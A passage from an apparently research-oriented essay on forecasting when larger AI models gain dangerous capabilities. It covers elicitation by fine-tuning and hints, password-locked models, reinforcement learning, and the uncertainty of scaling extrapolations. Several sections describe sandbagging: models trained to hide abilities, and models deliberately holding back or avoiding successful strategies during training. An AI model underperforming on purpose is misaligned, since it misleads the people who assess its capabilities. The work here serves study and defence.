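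A small training set also works well as a control here, because facts have to be learned one at a time. Donoway and colleagues compare this to collecting coupons. If a task requires n separate facts and each example contains one at random, it takes on average n × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n) examples to see them all, which is about 520 for 100 facts and about 7,500 for 1,000. A model that does well across such a task after ten examples cannot have learned the facts from them.

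Hints raise the same problem without any training. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) counts a model as having an ability if some reasonable prompt brings it out, but excludes prompts that provide the ability themselves. Translating French words with a French–English dictionary in the prompt, for example, would not count. Giving a model half of a worked solution falls between bringing out an ability and providing it. The model may only have to finish the arithmetic, whereas without the hint it would also have to find the approach.

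### When the ability is known to be there

Elicitation is hard to test on natural cases because nobody knows for certain which abilities a model has. Greenblatt and colleagues solved this in 2024 by hiding abilities themselves. They trained models to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. Then they tried to recover the good answers without the password.

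Fine-tuning on a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance on tasks with long answers, such as programming and mathematics, but MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, took a few hundred demonstrations. The answer in each MMLU example is a single letter, which provides less information about the task and is easier to memorise. Since an ability that was certainly present could still take several hundred examples to recover, a developer cannot use one number of examples as the dividing line between revealing an ability and teaching it.

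The experiment also included something close to a weaker-model control. To create the weak answers for the programming task, the researchers trained Pythia-1B to imitate the strong model. It still wrote poor programs, so training on good examples had a large effect only on the model that already had the ability.

Training a locked model on one subject usually unlocked the others, sometimes even when each subject had its own password. This is less relevant to small models in general. The training may work by removing a learned tendency to underperform across all subjects, which a model that is simply weak doesn't have.

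Recovery was less reliable with poorer training material. Demonstrations from Llama 7B, a weaker model, did not bring performance up to the level with the password, no matter how many were used. Reinforcement learning without demonstrations recovered most of the programming ability but did much worse on mathematics, where the locked model imitated such bad answers that it rarely produced a correct one to reinforce.

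Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025), in *The Elicitation Game*, have since built models with abilities hidden in a new way and compared more elicitation techniques on them. All such experiments measure how often elicitation misses a fully formed ability. They cannot show how often it produces one that was never there, and a small model's ability may be only half formed. Abilities may also be easier to recover when researchers have hidden them deliberately. In a test with tiny models, those whose abilities were locked from the start of training took two to four times as much data to unlock as those locked afterwards.

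### Abilities that arrive with an attention pattern

A developer could check for the same failure mode more directly by looking inside the model. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* did this for simple abilities in Pythia models with 14 to 410 million parameters. It examined attention heads, the parts of a language model that determine which earlier tokens it uses to predict the next one.

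In one task, the model is given a string of numbers, then the same string without its last number, and has to supply the missing number. The probability it assigns to the right number stays very low for much of training, then jumps between one saved checkpoint and the next. At the same point, some attention heads change from spreading their attention almost evenly to following clear patterns. For example, one attends to the previous token and another to the number the model has to copy.

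To test whether these patterns caused the jump, Baherwani and colleagues recorded them in the first checkpoint that could do the task and imposed them on the previous checkpoint, leaving the rest of that model unchanged. With patterns from the 16 most influential heads, the earlier checkpoint recovered most of the later one's performance. The same method worked on three other tasks, including continuing a numbered list.

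The earlier checkpoint must therefore have had nearly everything else it needed. This is encouraging for stress testing because it shows that a model can be close to an ability even when its score doesn't reflect this. But the missing patterns came from the later checkpoint, which a forecaster would not have. The researchers also chose the heads by how much each raised the probability of the right answer. Finally, the tasks are far simpler than the ones developers worry about.

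The study did not include fine-tuning the earlier checkpoint to see whether the same patterns would form. That experiment would be closer to what engineers do when they open a failed part, and it could test the suggestion that small and large models sometimes succeed through different circuits. The comparison would need a baseline, because even within a single 410-million-parameter model, two examples of the copying task shared on average only 23 percent of their most influential heads, against 5 percent expected by chance. An imperfect match would therefore not prove that fine-tuning had created a different mechanism.

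### Whether reinforcement learning adds new abilities

Reinforcement learning matters here because it trains the model on its own attempts, so it seems less likely than training on worked examples to supply the answer. Researchers still disagree about whether it adds abilities, and most of the evidence comes from comparing the trained model with many samples from its base model.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) found that the reasoning of models trained with reinforcement learning already appeared in samples from their base models, whereas training on a stronger model's answers could add new reasoning patterns. A forecaster should therefore be most suspicious of an ability that appears after fine-tuning on a stronger model's solutions.

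A smaller experiment in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) suggests the same thing. It examined 29 school mathematics problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. The base model solved all 29 within 64 samples. But about 24 percent of its single samples were already correct, so these problems were hardly beyond its ability. In a longer training run, accuracy rose from 30 to 41 percent, which the paper describes as a modest but genuine gain in reasoning.

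Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, traced most of a model's improvement to a small share of the tokens in its answers. Reinforcement learning raised the 4-billion-parameter model's success rate on 120 competition problems from 10.0 to 19.3 percent. They then had the base model write the answers, but used the trained model's preferred token wherever the two models' first choices differed. This replaced about 4 percent of the tokens and raised the base model's success rate to 18.4 percent. Just making the base model start with "Alright", the trained model's usual first word, raised it to 13.2 percent.

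The base model could evidently carry out most of the reasoning. But 4 percent of an average answer is about 250 tokens, and when the researchers used the base model's own first choice at those positions instead, it reached only 14.7 percent. As with the attention patterns, a model that already had the ability supplied what the base model lacked.

The opposite case depends on problems that the base model does not solve even with many samples. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning with a planned sequence of training can make such problems solvable, though it agrees that the standard method struggles with them. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey of both sides, cites a proof that a family of these algorithms cannot make progress if the base model never produces a correct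 answer.

This makes ordinary reinforcement learning a fairly safe stress to use for forecasting. When it produces an ability, that ability was probably already within the model's reach, and a larger model would likely show it more often.

### False alarms and missed warnings

A stress test can raise a false alarm by provoking a capability that larger models would not develop unaided. It can also fail to warn of a capability that is close, because the small model is too weak to succeed even with help and the developer wrongly concludes that the capability is far off.

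Heavier elicitation generally reduces missed warnings and increases false alarms. Suppose a developer tests a small model on 20 dangerous tasks, and the next model will be able to do five of them. Fine-tuning on ten examples might provoke two of those five and none of the others, so the developer misses three. Fine-tuning on 10,000 examples might provoke all five but also nine of the other 15, so nine of the 14 alarms are false.

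Neither rate is known for real tasks, and the main tests of the emergence law and the hint method used benchmarks that larger models learned. To measure false alarms, researchers would have to include tasks that small models can do with help but much larger models still fail without it.

Redwood Research treats the two errors very differently in its argument about when a developer can use the result of fine-tuning as an upper limit on what a particular model will do in use. For that limit to hold, whatever makes the model underperform on the test must also affect it on the training tasks. Training must then penalise that underperformance and succeed in removing it.

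Any of these conditions can fail. If a developer trains a model on five of ten dangerous tasks and the model deliberately holds back on only one of the other five, the training won't correct it. Human demonstrations may teach a model to work in a way that does not suit it. On RE-Bench, the test of machine-learning research, AI agents checked their score about eight times as often as the human experts did. There may also be too few demonstrations, or a model may keep reinforcement learning from finding successful strategies by avoiding them.

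Most of these failures make the model look weaker than it is. If elicitation instead teaches the model something new, an upper limit on its capability will be too high but will still hold. In a forecast, the same error makes the capability seem closer than it is. A developer can therefore risk this error when judging whether an existing model is safe, but needs stricter controls when using the result to predict what a larger model can do. Redwood Research's argument covers only the first use, because it concerns a particular model in a fixed setting.

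Missed warnings are usually more serious than false alarms, and harder to notice. A false alarm gives the developer a successful answer to examine, but when a small model fails with every kind of help, there is no such answer, and the cause of the failure could be the model, the examples or the testers. Hofstätter and colleagues note that people have brought out unsuspected abilities in models long after release.

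### Elicitation as a search for weak points

Even if the numbers from a stress test cannot be translated to a larger scale, the test can still reveal weaknesses, as HALT does for engineers. A developer who finds that small models can exploit software flaws after a few examples knows to look for that ability in checkpoints of the next large run. The developer can also prepare safeguards and collect better test tasks before they are needed.

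As Nelson's example shows, the developer should first ask whether the capability could occur in use. Suppose a small model learned to write malware from the fine-tuning examples. That may be a false alarm about what larger models will do unaided, but it is a real finding about misuse if attackers can get similar examples.

Acting on the finding can invalidate any forecast made from the same test. If a developer removes certain texts from the pretraining data in response, for example, the large model will differ from the small ones in more than size. Engineers avoid predicting life from highly accelerated life testing (HALT) for the same reason.

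Failing to provoke the capability is much weaker evidence than succeeding. A product that survives HALT has withstood harsher conditions than it will meet in service, but when a small model fails even with help, that doesn't show that the larger model would fail too, because the larger model will be more capable.

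## How uncertain the translation to frontier scale is

Even when a small model passes a dangerous task with help, and by the same means a larger model would use, the developer still has to estimate how much larger a model would need to be to pass unaided. That estimate can be off by a large factor. A logarithmic scale suits such errors: an error of 0.3 in the base-10 logarithm of training compute is a factor of about 2, and an error of 1 is a factor of 10.

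To make the estimate, the developer chooses a type of curve, fits it to noisy results from small models, extends it beyond the data, and applies it to a single large training run that may follow a different recipe. Each step adds error, and the errors that are easiest to measure may not be the largest.

### Fitting the curve

Some error remains in the forecast even if the developer has chosen the right equation. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (Zhao and Ren, 2026) illustrates this with synthetic training runs whose results follow a known kind of curve. The uncertainty band around the forecast widens as the target moves away from the small runs, because the effect of a small error in the slope grows with distance from the data.

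A standard formula gives the size of the effect for a straight line. Suppose a developer has five small models, evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale over a hundredfold range of compute, and their scores typically scatter around the line by an amount s. At a distance of d powers of ten from the middle of the range, the standard error of the line is

s × √(1/5 + d²/2.5)

This is 0.45s in the middle of the range and 0.77s at the largest of the five models. It is 1.3s for a model ten times larger than that, and 2.6s for one a thousand times larger.

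Snell and colleagues' four emergence-law forecasts from fine-tuning give a rough idea of real errors. They missed the true points by 0.003 to 0.064 nats, typically by about 0.04. At the rate LLaMA 2's loss fell with compute, 0.04 nats corresponds to about 0.16 on the logarithmic scale, or a factor of 1.5 in compute. That figure includes every kind of error, not just fitting error, but it comes from an easy case in which the target models shared a recipe with the small one and were only a few times larger.

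The published intervals were too narrow even for this easy case. Two of the four 90 percent intervals missed the true point. If the intervals had been accurate and the four forecasts independent, two or more misses would have had about a 5 percent chance.

### Choosing the equation

The life test of metal springs shows how much can depend on the equation. Engineers compressed springs repeatedly and stopped the test after 5 million cycles. They wanted to know when a tenth of the springs would fail if each compression were only 20 thousandths of an inch. In their equation, the logarithm of life changed in a straight line with

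(X^λ − 1) / λ

where X is the compression distance and λ is a number the engineers could vary. With λ = 1, life falls exponentially as compression increases. As λ approaches 0, the expression turns into the logarithm of X, and life falls as a power of compression.

Changing λ from 0 to 1 cut the estimated life from 900 million cycles to 84 million, a difference of about 1.0 on the logarithmic scale. The two equations differ most at gentle compression, where a logarithm changes quickly. Even the shorter estimate is about 17 times as long as the test.

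The engineers believed that λ was close to 0, but Escobar and Meeker point out that a cautious designer could assume λ = 1 and plan for the shorter life. Similarly, a developer could fit every equation that the data don't rule out and prepare for the earliest forecast. In the invented example, two emergence laws fitted the same fine-tuning runs, but their forecasts differed by 0.08 nats, which is a factor of slightly over 2 in compute at LLaMA 2's rate.

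Uncertainty about a constant can matter as much as uncertainty about the form of the equation. For the insulation tested at 170 volts per millimetre, the acceleration factor is 23 if the power is 9, but 11 if the power is 7 and 46 if it is 11.

More data from the small models may not settle which equation is right. Escobar and Meeker warn that accelerated tests can usually detect only the most serious faults in an equation. They also say simple equations with the right shape have generally been more useful than ones with many adjustable constants.

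An example from Patel and colleagues shows the same problem in a language model. They fitted three curves to the early checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, to forecast its final score on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible ending to a short passage. One curve used loss on web text, another the amount of training, and the third how well the model predicted expert solutions. All three fitted the early checkpoints well, but at about 18 times the compute, the web-text curve was off by 9 percentage points, the training curve by 11, and the expert-solutions curve by 0.3.

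### How far the forecast reaches

R. A. Evans objected to acceleration factors much larger than 10 because they tend to involve "lots of correct but irrelevant arithmetic". By this standard, the leads of 2 to 4 times from fine-tuning are modest, and leads of 1,000 times or more from hints are hard to believe.

Snell and colleagues consider their forecasting leads far shorter than high-stakes decisions may need, and compare them with the 1,000-fold lead that OpenAI reported for GPT-4. But OpenAI was forecasting performance on tasks where smaller models had already begun to succeed, which makes extrapolation much easier.

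Evans's caution follows from the arithmetic. If the slope of an acceleration model is uncertain by 20 percent, so is the logarithm of the acceleration factor. A factor of 5 could then be anything from 3.6 to 6.9, which is still useful, but a factor of 1,000 could be anything from about 250 to 4,000.

The results with hints partly support Evans. In experiments by van Adrichem and colleagues, masking and truncation failed beyond a factor of about ten, but logit mixing still worked at 1,000. Logit mixing also has an advantage over most oven tests, because the developer can measure the exchange rate between help and compute at many hint levels and model sizes. But it has succeeded on only one benchmark and one series of models, and engineers would want much more experience before trusting a factor of 1,000.

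### Luck in the training run

A forecast that is right about typical models of a given size may still be wrong about the one the developer trains. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin et al., 2025) showed that models of the same size can either learn a task or fail, depending on the random seed, and that scale changes the odds of learning it. One task was adding 40-digit numbers after training on numbers of up to 35 digits.

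Models with a single layer never managed the longer numbers, however wide they were. Once the models had enough layers, some runs suddenly succeeded, but most runs at that size still failed. A developer who trained one model of each size would probably have overestimated the size at which the ability emerges.

Training large language models from scratch many times would be too expensive, so Zhao and colleagues instead took Qwen2.5 models, reset the last attention layer and the output layer to random values, and continued training on news articles mixed with questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. They did this with 80 seeds. When MMLU made up 10 percent of the training data, the 0.5-billion-parameter models split into two groups. One group scored near zero because it had not learned to answer in the required format, and the other scored at or above the 25 percent expected from guessing.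 The 1.5-billion-parameter models all scored around 25 percent or higher.

This experiment is weaker evidence about frontier models than the addition experiment is about small ones, because most of each Qwen model was the same in all 80 runs and the split came largely from learning an answer format. Complete training runs could vary more or less than these did.

Pythia models trained to completion also varied by seed. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* reports that some of the smaller models never learned a simple copying task, while all ten models with 160 million parameters and all ten with 410 million did.

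Forecasting the loss accurately would not remove this uncertainty. In Zhao and colleagues' Qwen experiment, the models' overall training losses formed a single smooth cluster, but their MMLU results formed separate clusters. Those groups were visible in the loss on the MMLU answers, which sometimes also showed differences that did not appear in accuracy. A developer should therefore measure the probability a model gives to correct answers on the dangerous task, as well as its general loss.

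If the share of runs that learn a task rises from 16 to 84 percent as compute doubles, the compute at which the ability emerges varies between runs with a standard deviation of about 0.15 on a base-10 logarithmic scale. Training several small models at each size helps the developer locate the middle of this range, but does not reduce the chance variation in the single large run.

### When the large model follows a different recipe

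Developers change their data, architecture and training methods between generations. Models with equal pretraining loss don't always have equal abilities, so loss is an imperfect way to extend a forecast from one generation to the next.

This seems roughly true for some changes. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites a 2025 finding by Mayilvahanan and colleagues that loss corresponds to capability across model sizes, architectures and tokenizers, as long as the pretraining data stay the same. That condition matters because developers often change the data.

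Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, show that the data used to measure loss can change which training data looks better. They compared models trained on two collections of text, C4 and RedPajama, on CoQA, a question-answering test. When they measured loss on C4, the models trained on RedPajama reached good performance sooner as loss fell. When they measured it on program code, the order reversed.

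They also re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18 of them, or 39 percent. On the other 28, performance fell with scale, rose and fell, jumped suddenly, was very noisy or had no trend. Details of the test could also change the result. CommonsenseQA, one of the four benchmarks Snell and colleagues used, improved smoothly in one study but not in another that offered fewer answer choices. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, seemed to have no trend across models with a narrow range of losses, but a trend appeared over a wider range.

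Lourie and colleagues counted a task as predictable only if performance followed a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss, so they counted tasks with sudden jumps in performance as failures. Fine-tuning and hints are meant for those tasks, so the 39 percent doesn't estimate how often a forecast based on elicitation would work. The results still mean that a developer should check each task for a regular trend before extrapolating, because success on other tasks is weak evidence that one exists.

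Distillation, in which a model learns from the outputs of a stronger one, could break the link between loss and ability. Snell and colleagues say it is not well understood whether distilled models have the same abilities as other models with equal pretraining loss. If the small test models are distilled but the frontier model has no stronger model to learn from, the forecast may predict a capability too early. If only the large model is distilled, the forecast may predict the capability later than it appears.

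Reinforcement learning raises a similar problem. Loss predicted scores well in the chess experiments, where every model had the same kind of training, but it ranked Patel and colleagues' 18 reasoning models from different families poorly. Its average rank correlation with their true performance was 0.36. The correlation was 0.33 for rBridge, a more specialised measure that scores a model on an expert model's solutions and gives more weight to tokens to which the expert model assigned high probability.

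When the recipe changes, forecasts based on the old one will probably tend to overestimate the compute needed to reach a given capability, because developers adopt new methods that make models better. This happened with the early-2025 forecast for agents with simple scaffolds.

### Forecasts that use no elicitation

Eliciting a capability takes work and adds a translation step, so a developer should ask whether simpler measurements would work as well. The proxy metrics that Patel and colleagues published in May 2026 are among the best alternatives. The developer runs the model on an expert's solution and records how well it predicts each token, for example whether the correct token is among its top five predictions. Combining ten such measures with eight ways of weighting the tokens gives 80 possible proxies. The developer uses early checkpoints to choose a proxy whose trend is easy to extrapolate,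 then fits a curve from that proxy to accuracy.

On ten multiple-choice benchmarks, including HellaSwag, this method had less than half the average error of the simpler methods, but it was the most accurate on only five of the ten. On OpenBookQA, a science test, it was off by 6.9 percentage points, while the forecast based on the amount of training was almost exact.

| Forecast | Increase in compute | Error in percentage points |
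|---|---|---|
| Loss on web text, OLMo-3-7B | 18 times | 5.9 on average |
| Amount of training, OLMo-3-7B | 18 times | 5.5 on average |
| Proxy metrics, OLMo-3-7B | 18 times | 2.4 on average |
| Unaided accuracy, Delphi | 1,000 times | 13 |
| Hints by logit mixing, Delphi | 1,000 times | under 3 |

The OLMo and Delphi rows can't be compared fairly because they involve different models, benchmarks and distances. Comparing hints with the proxy metrics on the same models would give a better measure of the value of hints.

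Van Adrichem and colleagues compared hints with a simple proxy, the models' loss on worked solutions, on the easier problem of ranking seven weak models. One hinted attempt was as useful as five or six unaided ones. Ranking by loss was about as accurate as using two unaided attempts per problem on AIME, the mathematics competition, but slightly worse than chance on the expert questions of HLE.

Proxies take much less compute, because the model only has to read a solution once. They are particularly good for comparing training sets. In one test, Patel and colleagues used tiny models to predict which of two training sets would produce the better billion-parameter model. The predictions were right for more than 85 percent of pairs and used about a hundred-thousandth of the compute needed to train the larger model.

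But a developer also needs to know what proxy value corresponds to success. If none of its models has ever succeeded at a task, it has no successes to fit the curve to. Patel and colleagues extrapolated proxies on hard reasoning benchmarks to about four times the compute, but they did not forecast accuracy on those benchmarks.

Other developers' models can sometimes fill this gap. Van Adrichem and colleagues describe how the smaller Delphi models all scored at chance, so Will Held used outside models to relate loss to accuracy and forecast the accuracy of the largest Delphi model. This method works for a developer who is catching up with others, but not for a capability that no model has yet shown.

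Elicitation is most useful in that last case, because it produces real successes that a developer can fit a curve to. It also shows what people could already do with the small model, which no proxy measures directly. For tasks that small models sometimes complete unaided, a proxy or repeated sampling may be enough.

### A worked interval

An invented example shows how the errors combine. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP passes a dangerous task after elicitation. The developer estimates that elicitation has an acceleration factor of 5, or 0.7 on the logarithmic scale, so the forecast for unaided success is 24 + 0.7 = 24.7, which is 5 × 10^24 FLOP. The developer judges the standard errors to be as follows:

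| Source of error | Standard error (log₁₀ compute) | As a factor | Share of total variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fit | 0.15 | 1.4 | 10% |
| Choice of equation | 0.30 | 2.0 | 40% |
| Variation between runs | 0.15 | 1.4 | 10% |
| Change of recipe | 0.30 | 2.0 | 40% |
| All four, if independent | 0.47 | 3.0 | 100% |

Independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares:

√(0.15² + 0.3² + 0.15² + 0.3²) = 0.47

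If the total error follows a bell curve, a 90 percent interval extends 1.645 standard errors each way, which is 0.78 on the logarithmic scale, or a factor of about 6. Dividing and multiplying 5 × 10^24 FLOP by 6 gives an interval from about 8 × 10^23 to 3 × 10^25 FLOP, an uncertainty larger than the acceleration factor.

More fine-tuning runs would not help much, because removing the fit error completely would narrow the factor only from 6 to 5.5. Halving the uncertainty about the equation would narrow the factor to 4.5, but that would take a better theory or more experience with similar forecasts.

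Distance has no separate row because it increases the errors from the fit and the equation. Suppose the developer had needed an acceleration factor of 1,000 instead of 5, and those two errors grew in proportion to the factor's logarithm. The 90 percent interval would then run from the central forecast divided by about 270 to the central forecast multiplied by about 270. The logit-mixing forecast did far better than this, so errors may not always grow so fast, but a developer would need evidence before assuming slower growth.

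The recipe error could also shift the centre of the interval. If the developer expects the new recipe to have the same effect as doubling compute, the central forecast falls to 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP. The rest of the example ignores this shift.

The interval describes only unaided success. The 10^24 FLOP model is already dangerous when used by attackers who can apply the same elicitation as the testers.

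### Errors that occur together

Treating the four errors as independent is optimistic. The same few small models are used to fit the constants and to choose the equation, so an unlucky set of runs can distort both. A new recipe may also help large models more than small ones, which would change the shape of the curve as well as its position. Scaffolds can have a similar effect when their value changes with scale.

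| Relationship between the errors | Combined standard error | 90% interval: multiply or divide by |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.47 | 6 |
| Correlation of 0.5 between every pair | 0.72 | 15 |
| All errors rise and fall together | 0.90 | 30 |

The last row is an extreme case, but the middle row is plausible. If the errors had a correlation of 0.5, a developer who reported a factor of 6 would understate the range by a factor of 2.5 in each direction.

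### Using the failures already seen

The developer also knows that unaided models still fail at 10^24 FLOP, but the calculation ignores this, so its interval starts below that point. If the errors are independent, the bell curve puts about 7 percent of the probability below 10^24. Removing that part and rescaling the rest gives a 90 percent interval from 1.4 × 10^24 to 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP, with a median of 5.5 × 10^24.

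The failures therefore raise the lower end considerably and hardly change the upper end. This assumes that the developer has tested enough to be sure of the failure. If the only model of that size came from an unlucky training run, another model with the same compute might succeed, and the developer should raise the lower end by less.

To convert compute into time, the developer needs a growth rate, such as the doubling about every nine months that Pimpale and colleagues cited. That estimate dates from early 2025, so the table also shows results for fivefold growth every year. The months are counted from when the developer trains the 10^24 FLOP model, assuming that compute for the developer's largest runs grows at the stated rate.

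| Point in the trimmed interval | Training compute (FLOP) | Doubling every nine months | Fivefold every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early end | 1.4 × 10^24 | 4 months | 2 months |
| Median | 5.5 × 10^24 | 22 months | 13 months |
| Late end | 3.1 × 10^25 | 45 months | 26 months |

For a 95 percent chance of having safeguards ready in time, the developer would need to finish them within four months at the slower growth rate, even though the median forecast is almost two years away. Better algorithms could shorten these times further. With errors this large, the forecast is mainly a reason to start preparing at once and to test the next model carefully, and is much less useful for predicting a date.

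### Checking the interval against past models

The standard errors in the example are guesses. A developer could replace them with measured ones by backtesting, which means forecasting results for models that already exist and comparing the forecasts with the actual results. For each task, the developer would forecast the compute at which unaided success would appear, using only small models and methods that predate the large model, and record the error on the logarithmic scale. The spread of these errors would include the effects of luck and changed recipes, so the developer would not need to estimate each one separately.

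Withholding the largest model from a single series is easier but tests less. Zhao and Ren recommend checking a curve against withheld scales and repeated seeds before using it to plan a larger run. This check can reveal a bad fit or a bending curve, but it cannot measure errors from a new training recipe when every model in the series used the same recipe.

A useful backtest needs many independent cases, and few exist. Suppose a developer has errors from five past generations, with a standard deviation of 0.47 in log10 units. If that were the true spread, the 90 percent interval for a sixth error would extend a factor of about 6 in either direction. Five errors are too few to establish the true spread, so the standard prediction formula gives a factor of about 13 instead.

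Adding tasks helps less than it seems to, because twenty tasks tested on the same generation share the same small models, the same large model and the same change of recipe. If the errors on any two tasks have a correlation of 0.5, the twenty tasks estimate the average error only about as well as two independent tasks would. A new method that makes all capabilities appear early, for example, would make most of the twenty forecasts wrong at once.

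It is also hard to tell from a few forecasts whether intervals are too narrow. Suppose a developer's 90 percent intervals contain the truth only 70 percent of the time. In ten independent forecasts, there would still be about a 15 percent chance that at least nine intervals contained the truth, and the developer could easily conclude that the intervals were accurate.

To measure false alarms, the backtest must also include tasks that large models continued to fail. The developer should choose the tasks, the equation and the pass mark before looking at the large model's results. Backtesting is difficult with public data because few public model series use the same training recipe throughout. The large developers have trained many more small models and could run better backtests on their own records, but they too have only a few generations of frontier models to check against.
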